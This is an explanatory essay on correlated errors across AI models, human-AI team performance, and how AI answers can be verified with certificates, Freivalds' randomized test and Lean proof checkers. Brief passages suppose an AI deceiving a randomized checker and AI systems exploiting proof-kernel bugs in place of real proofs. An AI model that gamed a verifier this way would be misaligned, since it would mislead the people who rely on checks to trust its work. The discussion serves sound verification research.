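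Chen argues that correlations between pairs of models can miss how often all the models are wrong at once. Suppose three models are each wrong on two of four cases. If the first is wrong on cases 1 and 2, the second on 1 and 3, and the third on 1 and 4, all three are wrong on case 1. If the third is instead wrong on cases 2 and 3, they are never all wrong on the same case. Each pair shares exactly one error in both examples, so the correlations are the same.

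No method that picks one of the models' answers can succeed when all the answers are wrong. On Chen's easier tests, all 15 models failed on 3.3% of questions, which limits any such method to 96.7% accuracy. The best single model scored 92.3%, and four automatic methods for choosing a model for each question closed at most 9% of the gap between that score and the limit. In a larger test, 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Some of the 17 may have faulty answer keys, which would make every model appear wrong.

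A majority vote can also lose correct answers that some models found. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Using models from different families reduces the problem less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they both accept the same one at a rate of

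p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In one of the study's tests, which read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. For two models that each accept 20% of false claims, that difference would reduce shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both models' error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce shared errors to 4.2%. The measured rates of shared errors were 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With another way of reading the models' judgements, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. So a more accurate second model is often a better choice than one that merely comes from another company.

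Repeated answers from one model help even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Runs of the same model varied independently around that model's average answer to each question, so averaging many runs removed the variation but left the model's typical error on that question. Different models had similar typical errors, with correlations of about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme values.

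*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation comes from events that surprised everyone, as with the coin tosses. But all three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts cannot remove this shared bias.

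Models still differ enough that the choice of team affects accuracy. Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models, using 113 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best team included Grok 4, which was the third most accurate model on its own. Leaving it out lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because other models made similar predictions. The researchers chose and scored the teams on the same questions, so the gains may be smaller on new questions.

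### People and models on the same cases

Combining a model's judgement with a person's may help more than combining it with another model's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites Zöller and colleagues, who compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written medical cases. The models' errors differed more from the physicians' errors than from one another.

But some cases are hard for everyone. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with five AI systems on 150 primary-care cases. All five systems gave the wrong leading diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those, so did every physician who answered. Eight cases are too few for a precise estimate, and a mistake in the reference diagnosis would also make everyone look wrong. Engineers found a similar pattern in 1986 when they tested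 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance.

Amoei and colleagues recommend that before adopting an AI system, hospitals measure how often it and their clinicians are wrong about the same patients. In their hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven. The error correlation is only 0.10, but that is enough to double the shared errors.

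The model is still right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong, but it is hard to know when to follow it. Always following the model would leave 75 errors, while someone who always knew which of the two to believe would make only the 15 errors they share. Amoei and colleagues suggest sending cases where the two disagree to a second clinician, who judges them independently.

The overlap can also grow once the clinician and the model see each other's answers. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have each record an answer before seeing the other's.

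## Do AI systems find what people miss, and do mixed groups gain from it?

An AI system that makes different mistakes from a person can improve their joint judgement. In research, it could also suggest ideas that nobody in the field would think of. King explains that people miss links like the one between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome because nobody can read all the relevant papers. Artiles and colleagues built a method to search for ideas that researchers would not think of themselves.

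### Scoring ideas by who could have had them

Artiles and colleagues started with 16,068 papers about language models, published at major AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. An AI system broke each paper into short statements of its methods and insights, and a program grouped similar statements from different papers into 273 "idea atoms". The average paper contains between three and four atoms. They treat any three atoms as a possible research direction, which gives about 3.35 million combinations.

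The method gives each combination two scores. Coherence measures how plausible it is that the atoms belong in one paper. A small neural network learns this from real papers by predicting each atom from the ones before it. If S is a combination of the atoms a₁ to aₙ, its coherence is

C(S) = (1/n) Σ log p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

The score is high if papers that contain the earlier atoms also tend to contain the later ones.

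Availability measures how close a combination of atoms is to what people in the field already know. The researchers split each author's published atoms into two sets and trained a second network to recognise which sets came from the same author. The network learns which atoms tend to go together in one person's work, even if that person has never used them in the same paper. To score a new combination, the network compares it with all 39,791 authors and takes the median similarity among the closest ones. Using the median prevents a single author with very broad interests from making an idea count as available to the field.

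Both scores are then expressed in standard deviations from the average, and the method ranks combinations by

F = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability,

where β sets how strongly it avoids familiar ideas. Suppose one combination is 2 standard deviations above average in coherence and average in unavailability, while another is 1 above average in both. With β at 0, the first wins by 2 to 1. With β at 0.7, the second wins by 1 to 0.6. Artiles and colleagues used 0.7 to choose 300 combinations, and the language model Claude Opus 4.7 turned them into short proposals.

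To test the availability score, the researchers took people whose first papers in the collection appeared in 2025. For each person, they picked three atoms that the person had used in separate papers but never together, and removed them from the person's record. When the network then matched people to combinations, it ranked the right match above a wrong one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score therefore contains some information about what a person could think of, but not much.

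### Language models repeat familiar ideas

Artiles and colleagues also gave the full list of atoms to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked for novel but feasible combinations. Each model produced one set of 300 through separate requests and another in a single request, where it could see its earlier ideas. The table compares these sets with the method's choices and with random combinations. The effective number of ideas is 1 if all 300 are identical and 300 if no two share an atom.

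| Source of the 300 ideas | Effective number of ideas | Ideas sharing two or more atoms with another in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, separate requests | 57 | 96% |
| Gemini, separate requests | 97 | 94% |
| Gemini, single request | 183 | 94% |
| Claude, single request | 198 | 82% |
| Artiles and colleagues' method | 225 | 51% |
| Random choice | 250 | 8% |

When asked for ideas in separate requests, the two models also repeated each other. About 5% of the distinct combinations they produced appeared in both sets, whereas two random sets of 300 would almost never share one. People who ask these models for new ideas one at a time are therefore likely to get the same few ideas as everyone else. Asking for many ideas at once helps a great deal, but the models' combinations also stayed closer than the method's to what existing authors would propose.

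Variety alone is easy to get, since random choice produced the most. The evidence about quality is weaker. Ten paid raters with postgraduate degrees each judged one idea from each source, so the ratings cover only ten ideas per source. The method and Claude both averaged 4.03, compared with 3.75 for random combinations and 3.68 for Gemini. Claude also wrote up all the proposals, which may have made even the random combinations look sensible. In a larger comparison, the language model GPT-5.5 chose the method's ideas in 55.6% of their match-ups and Gemini's in 54.4% of theirs. GPT-5.5 was told to favour coherent ideas that the field was unlikely to have, which are the same kind of ideas the method searches for. Tiptree, a company that develops research-discovery tools, funded the work, and two of the authors co-founded the company.

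The models' ideas also shifted towards a familiar topic after the researchers had chosen them. An automated research system refined ten ideas from each source, ran small experiments and wrote reports. Two of Claude's ten ideas were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, but eight of the ten resulting reports were. None of the method's ideas shifted in this way. An unusual idea may therefore be of little use if the system developing it moves it towards a popular subject.

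### Predicting the next year's papers

Artiles and colleagues also tested whether their scores could predict later research. They rebuilt the method using only papers from before 2025, which gave 191 atoms and about 1.14 million combinations. They then counted how many of the 2,424 combinations in the 2025 papers were among the method's top 10,000.

When the method ranked by coherence alone, its list contained 762 of the 2,424 combinations, 35.9 times as many as a random list would. Most of these were not new. The method found 733 of the 1,013 combinations that had already appeared together in an earlier paper (72%), but only 29 of the 1,411 that had not (2%). The 35.9 figure therefore mainly reflects how often researchers reuse combinations.

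Giving some weight to unavailability improved the search for new combinations. With β at 0.4, the list contained 40 of the 1,411 new combinations, 3.24 times as many as expected by chance, while the total fell from 762 to 453. The combination in *Judge Decoding*, a paper about making language models generate text faster, ranked 1,489th by coherence alone and first with β at 0.5. But with β at 0.6, the list contained 16 of the new combinations, about 1.3 times chance, and at 0.9 it contained no 2025 combinations.

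This test cannot fully show whether the unavailable ideas are good. An idea that researchers proposed within a year was not very unavailable to them, and one they did not propose may have been a valuable idea they overlooked or a bad one they were right to ignore. Artiles and colleagues accept that one year is too short and that the best evidence would be whether such ideas eventually lead to productive research. Their method also only recombines existing ideas, so it could not propose the kind of new concept that people may be unable to form.

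### Similar theories, less accurate crowds

Language models also resemble one another when they try to explain data. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 language models with 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students. The participants had to predict which features of an academic paper, such as the share of female authors, go with a discussion of racial or gender inequality. They also had to propose a theory to explain the pattern.

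The researchers compared the theories by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. On average, human theories were about 2.4 times as far from the centre of their group as AI theories from theirs. A clustering program placed 92% to 100% of the AI theories in dense clusters, compared with 10% to 32% of the human ones.

The researchers scored the predictions against associations that a machine-learning analysis found in a large collection of papers. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The table shows the average individual scores and the scores of each group's combined prediction. A pair of features is two features whose effects depend on each other.

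| Prediction | Average person | Average model | All people combined | All models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial inequality, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender inequality, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Racial inequality, pairs of features | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |

In the first row, individual people and models were about equally accurate, but combining predictions helped people much more. The human crowd kept its advantage on single features when the researchers compared groups of equal size, so the advantage did not come from having more people (73) than models (25). In the other two rows, the crowds' scores were too close to tell which was better. On a fourth task, which used pairs of features for gender inequality, both people and models were close to chance.

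These results suggest that a mixed crowd could do well, but the researchers did not report testing one. A mixed crowd would also have had some blind spots, because people and models both tended to look for gender-related features only when the topic was gender. Only 18 of the 98 participants realised that the share of female authors strongly predicted whether a paper discussed racial inequality.

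A group that chose the most impressive theory might also choose badly. Independent raters who did not know where the theories came from preferred the AI ones, which were longer and more complicated. A language model that rated all the theories tended to rate those with more causal steps higher, but these theories did not make more accurate predictions.

After seeing the correct associations, the models changed their theories 42% more than people did, on average. People changed theirs more when their predictions had been worse, but the size of the models' revisions had no clear relation to how wrong they had been. A large revision by a model is therefore not a reliable sign that its first theory was bad.

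### Mixed groups usually trail their best member

Different ideas and mistakes are useful to a mixed group only if the group can turn them into better answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from more than 100 studies and found that, on average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. A 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found a larger shortfall of 0.35, but this falls to 0.20 without 8 of the 54 experiments, whose results were unusual. The larger figure is therefore not clear evidence that generative AI has made the problem worse.

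In the 2024 review, combinations of people and AI gained when the person was better than the AI and lost when the AI was better, possibly because someone who is good at a task can more easily tell when the AI is wrong. Overruling an AI can also do more harm when the AI is stronger. That review's results also differed between decision tasks and creation tasks. In the 2026 review, the AI alone was much better than people at decisions but about equal to them at creating things, which may explain part of that difference.

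The 2026 review found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task than when they did not. Dividing the work means that the person does not have to judge every AI answer, but somebody still has to decide who does what. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that they tested many features of the experiments, including this one, separately, and that experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways.

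### Why a weaker physician can improve a model

Some mixed groups outperform every one of their members. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with the answers of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The written cases came from an online platform for medical professionals. Each case's author supplied the correct diagnosis, and licensed professionals checked it.

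The physicians and models worked separately, each giving one diagnosis or a ranked list. A program matched different names for the same disease. A diagnosis then received 1 point each time it was ranked first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and contributors that had done well on a separate set of cases were given more weight. Suppose a physician and two models each put a different wrong diagnosis first and the correct one second. With equal weights, each wrong diagnosis gets 1 point and the correct one wins with 1.5. If both models put the same wrong diagnosis first, that diagnosis wins with 2.

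One physician and one model together were more accurate than either alone. Most of the models were more accurate than the average physician, so physicians who improved a model's results must have added something other than higher accuracy. When a model's five suggestions missed the correct diagnosis, an individual physician's answer still included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. Even the worst model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped a little.

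The gains still depended on ability. The best models improved the physicians' results most, while the best model gained least from adding physicians. Today's models are stronger than those in the study, so adding one physician would probably help them less. The gain may also be smaller in ordinary practice, because the platform's editors may have chosen cases for their educational value and left out common, straightforward ones. But the study does show that a group can benefit when its members make different mistakes, without anyone having to decide whom to trust.

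### An 83% score says little about teamwork

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced much higher accuracy for a newer system, MAI-DxO. The system coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right in 80% and the physicians in 47%.

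The system was much more accurate than the physicians it was compared with, but these figures don't measure whether a physician could improve on its answers. Suppose the system gets 83 of 100 difficult cases right and a physician gets 36 right. The table shows how many cases someone could get right if they always knew which of the two to believe.

| How the physician's correct answers overlap with the system's | System's 17 errors that the physician gets right | Best possible joint score |
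|---|---|---|
| The system also gets all 36 right | 0 | 83 |
| The two are right or wrong independently | About 6 | About 89 |
| The physician gets every case that the system misses | 17 | 100 |

The same two accuracy figures fit all three rows. To find out which row is closest to reality, researchers would need to measure how often physicians are right in cases the system gets wrong, as Zöller and colleagues did.

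The comparison included only general practitioners and general internists, although specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. A specialist might know the diseases that the system misses. The report also attributes much of the system's improvement to stronger underlying models, with a further gain from the panel of agents. The results come from simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that a hospital study is planned.

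### People get a stuck model moving

A word game tests the benefits that Hong and Page described more closely, because players build on each other's solutions and a computer scores every attempt. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked players to find a hidden word such as "compass". After each guess, players saw a score for how close their word was in meaning to the hidden one. An exact match scored about 202. Each game was a relay of ten rounds, and the player in each round saw the best guess from the previous round, then made ten guesses.

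In mixed games, either a person or the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, chosen at random, played each round. The table shows the average of each round's best score and the share of guesses in a game that were different words.

| Players | Average best score | Share of different words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 only | 64.1 | 0.29 |
| Gemini only | 65.3 | 0.37 |
| Gemini and GPT-5.1 | 72.8 | 0.37 |
| People and Gemini | 87.8 | 0.58 |

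People working alone used the most varied words (0.86) but scored lower than people who took turns. Of the three kinds of group, mixed groups scored highest, followed by all-human groups and then all-Gemini groups. Gemini was worse at the game than people, so the mixed groups' advantage over all-human groups could not have come from adding a better player.

People and Gemini searched differently. When the best guess so far was poor, people often tried something unrelated. When Gemini played only with copies of itself, it stayed close to the best guess in 99% of rounds, so the group got stuck around the wrong meaning. In mixed groups, staying close to the best guess was useful once a person had found a more promising area. Gemini did much better in mixed groups than with only copies of itself, while people's individual scores barely changed.

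*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews research on human groups that helps explain this. Groups did best when their members' habits counterbalanced the effects of their organisation. A relay that passes on only the best guess already encourages everyone to search in the same place, so it benefits from members who search elsewhere. Making Gemini's choices more random produced somewhat more varied words but no higher scores.

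The mixed groups' main advantage was speed. They led in the early and middle rounds, but human groups caught up in the last two. The result is also specific to a simple task and to two models from 2025. The players always knew which guess was best, whereas a research team would have to work that out.

### When discussion helps

Most teams discuss their answers without an exact score to guide them. *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such discussion helps on medical multiple-choice questions with known answers. Participants answered the questions alone, discussed them in a text chat and answered again. In one experiment, pairs of leading models, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, talked to each other. In another, 30 medical students each talked to the older model GPT-4 Turbo.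 The table shows how often the initially stronger and weaker members were right.

| Pair | Stronger member, before and after | Weaker member, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Two models | 80.3% → 77.7% | 71.9% → 78.0% |
| Student and model | 76.8% → 82.7% | 52.6% → 81.5% |

The two models' accuracy scores moved towards each other, so the stronger model's score fell. Part of that fall could be chance, since the model that scores higher on the first attempt has often been lucky. But the same effect should also have lowered the stronger member's second score in the student pairs, and that score rose.

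Sheffer and colleagues explain the difference by looking at what each member knew when the other was unsure. For students, they used self-reported confidence, and for models, how often repeated runs gave the same answer. In the student pairs, the stronger member had low confidence on 106 of 561 questions. It was right on only 24.5% of those, while its partner was right on 67.0%. Taking the partner's answer each time would therefore have raised its overall accuracy by

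(106/561) × (67.0 − 24.5) ≈ 8.0 percentage points.

The actual gain was 5.9 points. For pairs of models, the same calculation gave zero, because the weaker model was not more accurate than the stronger one at any level of confidence. A useful partner therefore has to make different mistakes and also know the answer when the other member is unsure. However, the measure predicts a particular team's gain from discussion poorly. Across 56 groups, it reduced the squared prediction error by only 9%.

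In 26 of the 30 student pairs, the model was more accurate than the student, yet the model's accuracy still rose from 77.4% to 83.0%. This gain came from the student's different knowledge. In 774 other cases, students saw the model's answer without a proper discussion, and their accuracy rose from 76.7% to 90.8%. They benefited mostly from the model's ability, since copying its answers would have given them 90.1%.

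The students chose which questions to discuss and tended to pick ones they were unsure about, so the gains might have been smaller on a random selection. The pairs of a student and a model also had different questions and a different model from the pairs of models, so the comparison does not show that adding a person caused the improvement. It also does not show that an AI partner is better than a human one. When students discussed other questions in groups of three, the best student in each group improved from 80.3% to 85.3%, a similar gain. Students who answered those questions again without discussion barely improved.

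The conversations show how hard it can be to know when to accept the other's answer. In one, the model had low confidence in a wrong answer, and the student corrected it by explaining a rule about prescribing for children. In another, an unsure student with a wrong answer challenged the model, then accepted its correct one. A third conversation looked much like the second, except that the student was right at first and the model was wrong. The model had the highest possible confidence in its answer, and the student switched to it and became more confident.

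## When can an answer be checked without following the reasoning behind it?

If someone asks an AI system for the factors of 8,051 and it answers 83 and 97, they can multiply the two numbers and see that the answer is right, whether the system reasoned well, guessed or looked it up. They don't have to decide how far to trust the system, as a medical student does when disagreeing with it about a diagnosis.

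### Certificates

The factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is not prime. A certificate is extra information that makes an answer easy to check, no matter how someone found it. Anyone given these factors can confirm the answer with one multiplication instead of having to search for a factor. In 2020, researchers used the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core to factor a 250-digit number, but a laptop can multiply the factors in a fraction of a second.

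A certificate can also show that something is impossible. Suppose an AI system reports that no rota can cover a clinic's seven night shifts next week if each nurse works at most one night. The manager cannot try every rota. But if the system adds that only two nurses are free on any of Friday, Saturday and Sunday nights, the manager can confirm this from the staff calendar and see that two nurses cannot cover three nights. Philip Hall proved in 1935 that whenever a rota like this is impossible, some group of shifts has too few people available to cover it, so the manager can always ask the system to identify such a group.

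Ana and Tom's 12-kilometre errand route has a similar certificate. Any trip has to go from home to one of the two places, then to the other, then home again. Each of these three legs is at least 4 kilometres, so we can tell that the route is the shortest possible without knowing which heuristic found it.

### Freivalds' test

Randomness can make an answer cheap to check even without a certificate. In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two grids with n rows and n columns by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. Suppose an AI system receives the matrices A and B and returns a matrix C, which it says is their product. One round of the test has three steps:

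1. Toss a coin n times to make a random list r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r and compare Cr with A(Br).

If C is correct, the two lists always match, so a mismatch proves that C is wrong. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes about n² multiplications. Each round does this three times, for a total of about 3n² multiplications, without calculating AB.

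For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The table shows what happens if the system returns 51 instead of 50.

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

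Two of the four equally likely lists expose the error. The chance is never lower than one half, whatever the error is. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry d that is not zero, say in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then

d·rⱼ + s,

where s depends only on the other coin tosses. If rⱼ is 0, this equals s, and if rⱼ is 1, it equals s + d. These two values cannot both be zero, so at least one of the two results of coin toss j exposes the error.

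Each round therefore misses an error with probability at most 1/2, and 20 rounds with fresh coin tosses all miss it with probability at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows, 20 rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method. For matrices with 100 rows, 20 rounds take 600,000 and the schoolbook method takes a million, so one might as well recalculate the whole product.

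The guarantee comes from the coin tosses, so it holds however unreliable the system is, and even if the system is trying to deceive the checker, provided the checker tosses the coins after receiving C. With advance access to r = (1, 0), the system could put anything in the second column of C and still pass the test. The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic. If the computer rounds its numbers, A(Br) and Cr will differ slightly even for a correct answer, so the test has to ignore small differences and may miss small errors.

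Even if only one in 1,000 of a system's matrix products were right, about 99.9% of those that passed 20 rounds of checking would be right. Computer scientists have extended the idea to interactive proofs, in which a weak checker asks random questions of a much more powerful system.

### How a proof checker works

The certificate for a mathematical theorem is a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines this as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

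A proof checker such as Lean needs a formal statement, which says in code exactly what the theorem claims, and a formal proof, which gives every step. A small program called the kernel then checks the steps. Suppose a proof has established that a number n is divisible by 4, and then uses a library theorem that every number divisible by 4 is even. The kernel confirms that the theorem's condition matches what the proof has established about the same n, and accepts that n is even. This matching doesn't depend on the strategy behind the proof, so the kernel accepts even a strange, roundabout proof if each step follows.

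A person, a language model or any other program can write the proof, because only the kernel that checks it has to be right. This is why Lean's developers keep the kernel small. Proofs can use results from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which according to Hales contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

Until recently, few mathematicians used proof checkers for new work because writing formal proofs took so long. The formal proof of Hales's best-known theorem, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

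### What people still have to inspect

A proof that passes the kernel is only as good as its statement, the definitions in the statement, the axioms and the kernel itself.

The statement checked in Lean may not be the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily be misled. The code is still valuable where it covers the main result. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the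 three had Lean code.

Even a short statement can depend on long definitions. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a large family of algebraic structures. To understand its formal statement, a reader must understand about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the most complicated definitions, and considered the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The reasoning is that if a definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But a proof rules out only errors that would make the theorem false. A definition that let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove.

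Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add one, so a file could assume the result it was supposed to prove. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind any theorem, and most proofs need only the three standard ones. Accepting Lean's logic means accepting slightly more than the usual axioms of set theory. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that, for statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, Lean's logic proves exactly the same results as those axioms plus the assumption that there are infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", a kind of extremely large infinite set.

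The kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar produced a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did Nanoda, a separately written checker. But the proof was wrong and exploited a bug in the kernel, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) explains. The post's author knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed.

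A second checker that makes the same mistakes as the first adds little, as does a second AI system whose errors are correlated with the first's. Lean's developers responded partly by adding checkers that are likely to fail in different ways. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. Claude also wrote a formal proof that con-leche cannot accept a contradiction, provided that set theory has none. The proof covers the checking method but not the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program, so the developers made a second version, con-ron, in another programming language whose software is unlikely to have the same bug.

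The proof about con-leche relies on Lean's official kernel, so the argument is partly circular. The bigger practical worry was that AI systems might exploit kernel bugs instead of writing real proofs, but Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen any system try this unless explicitly asked to.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero only at points on one particular line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published only Lean code and a four-page note. The code has about 17 million lines, which would fill 340,000 pages at 50 lines a page.

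The statement that people had to understand, a single line of code in Mathlib, is that if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because zeta is undefined at 1, but Mathlib still has to assign zeta a value there, since every function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted this line, but 17 million lines of other code could in principle have changed its meaning. Volunteers therefore wrote the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. The final checks ran on an exported copy of the proof that contained only logical steps, so malicious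 code in the original files could not interfere.

Sutherland (2026) and Rubinstein (2026) published detailed records of their checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, respectively. The table shows who confirmed what.

| Who | Date | What they confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Sutherland | 20 November | All 175,187 files compile, the proof uses only the three standard axioms, the statements match, and Nanoda and con-leche accept the whole proof |
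| Rubinstein | 21 November | The files compile, the axioms are the standard ones, and Lean's own kernel and Nanoda accept the proof |
| Lean and Mathlib communities | 21 November | The statement and proof are correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof |
| Rubinstein | 26 November | Six checkers accept a much shorter version of the proof |

Con-leche checked the whole proof in just over three minutes on a large computer. But when Xena's author tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to give him access to one with 500 gigabytes of memory. Most people will have to trust that others have run the checks, but anyone with a big enough machine can repeat them.

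Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to run their checks. Claude only operated the checkers, whereas asking it whether the proof was right would have been worrying. Both men also published files that let others repeat the work, and other people reached the same result.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted the shorter version. It proves the same statements in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. Another version, of about 300,000 lines, is easier to read.

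Rubinstein has been writing an account in ordinary mathematical language with the help of several AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduced the hypothesis to 13 other statements without fully proving any of them. By then, the checkers had accepted the complete proof.

### Which Navier–Stokes problem did OpenAI solve?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = νΔu + f and ∇·u = 0.

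Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how thick it is) and f any outside force. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for settling whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly must always keep moving smoothly. The official problem description lists four statements, and proving any one of them counts as a solution.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
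|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unlimited | None | The motion always stays smooth |
| B | Repeating | None | The motion always stays smooth |
| C | Unlimited | Smooth | The motion can break down |
| D | Repeating | Smooth | The motion can break down |

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. OpenAI assigned A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, encouraged different approaches, and later passed the most useful ideas between groups.

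OpenAI's collection of Lean code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, proves two results for every positive viscosity. The first is that in unlimited space, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. The second is the same statement for repeating space, without the bounded-energy condition.

In the written proof, the fluid starts at rest, and the force creates a vortex that shrinks and speeds up until its speed becomes infinite. An infinitely strong force could obviously do this. The difficulty was to make the fluid's own motion cause the infinite speed while the force stayed smooth, which Quanta Magazine explains as mathematically well behaved.

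The proof does not show whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people mean this question when they refer to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI was still right to say that it had resolved the official problem, because C is one of the four statements. No proof checker could have determined whether the headline was misleading, since the forced and unforced versions both have precise formal statements. People had to read the code to see which version it proved.

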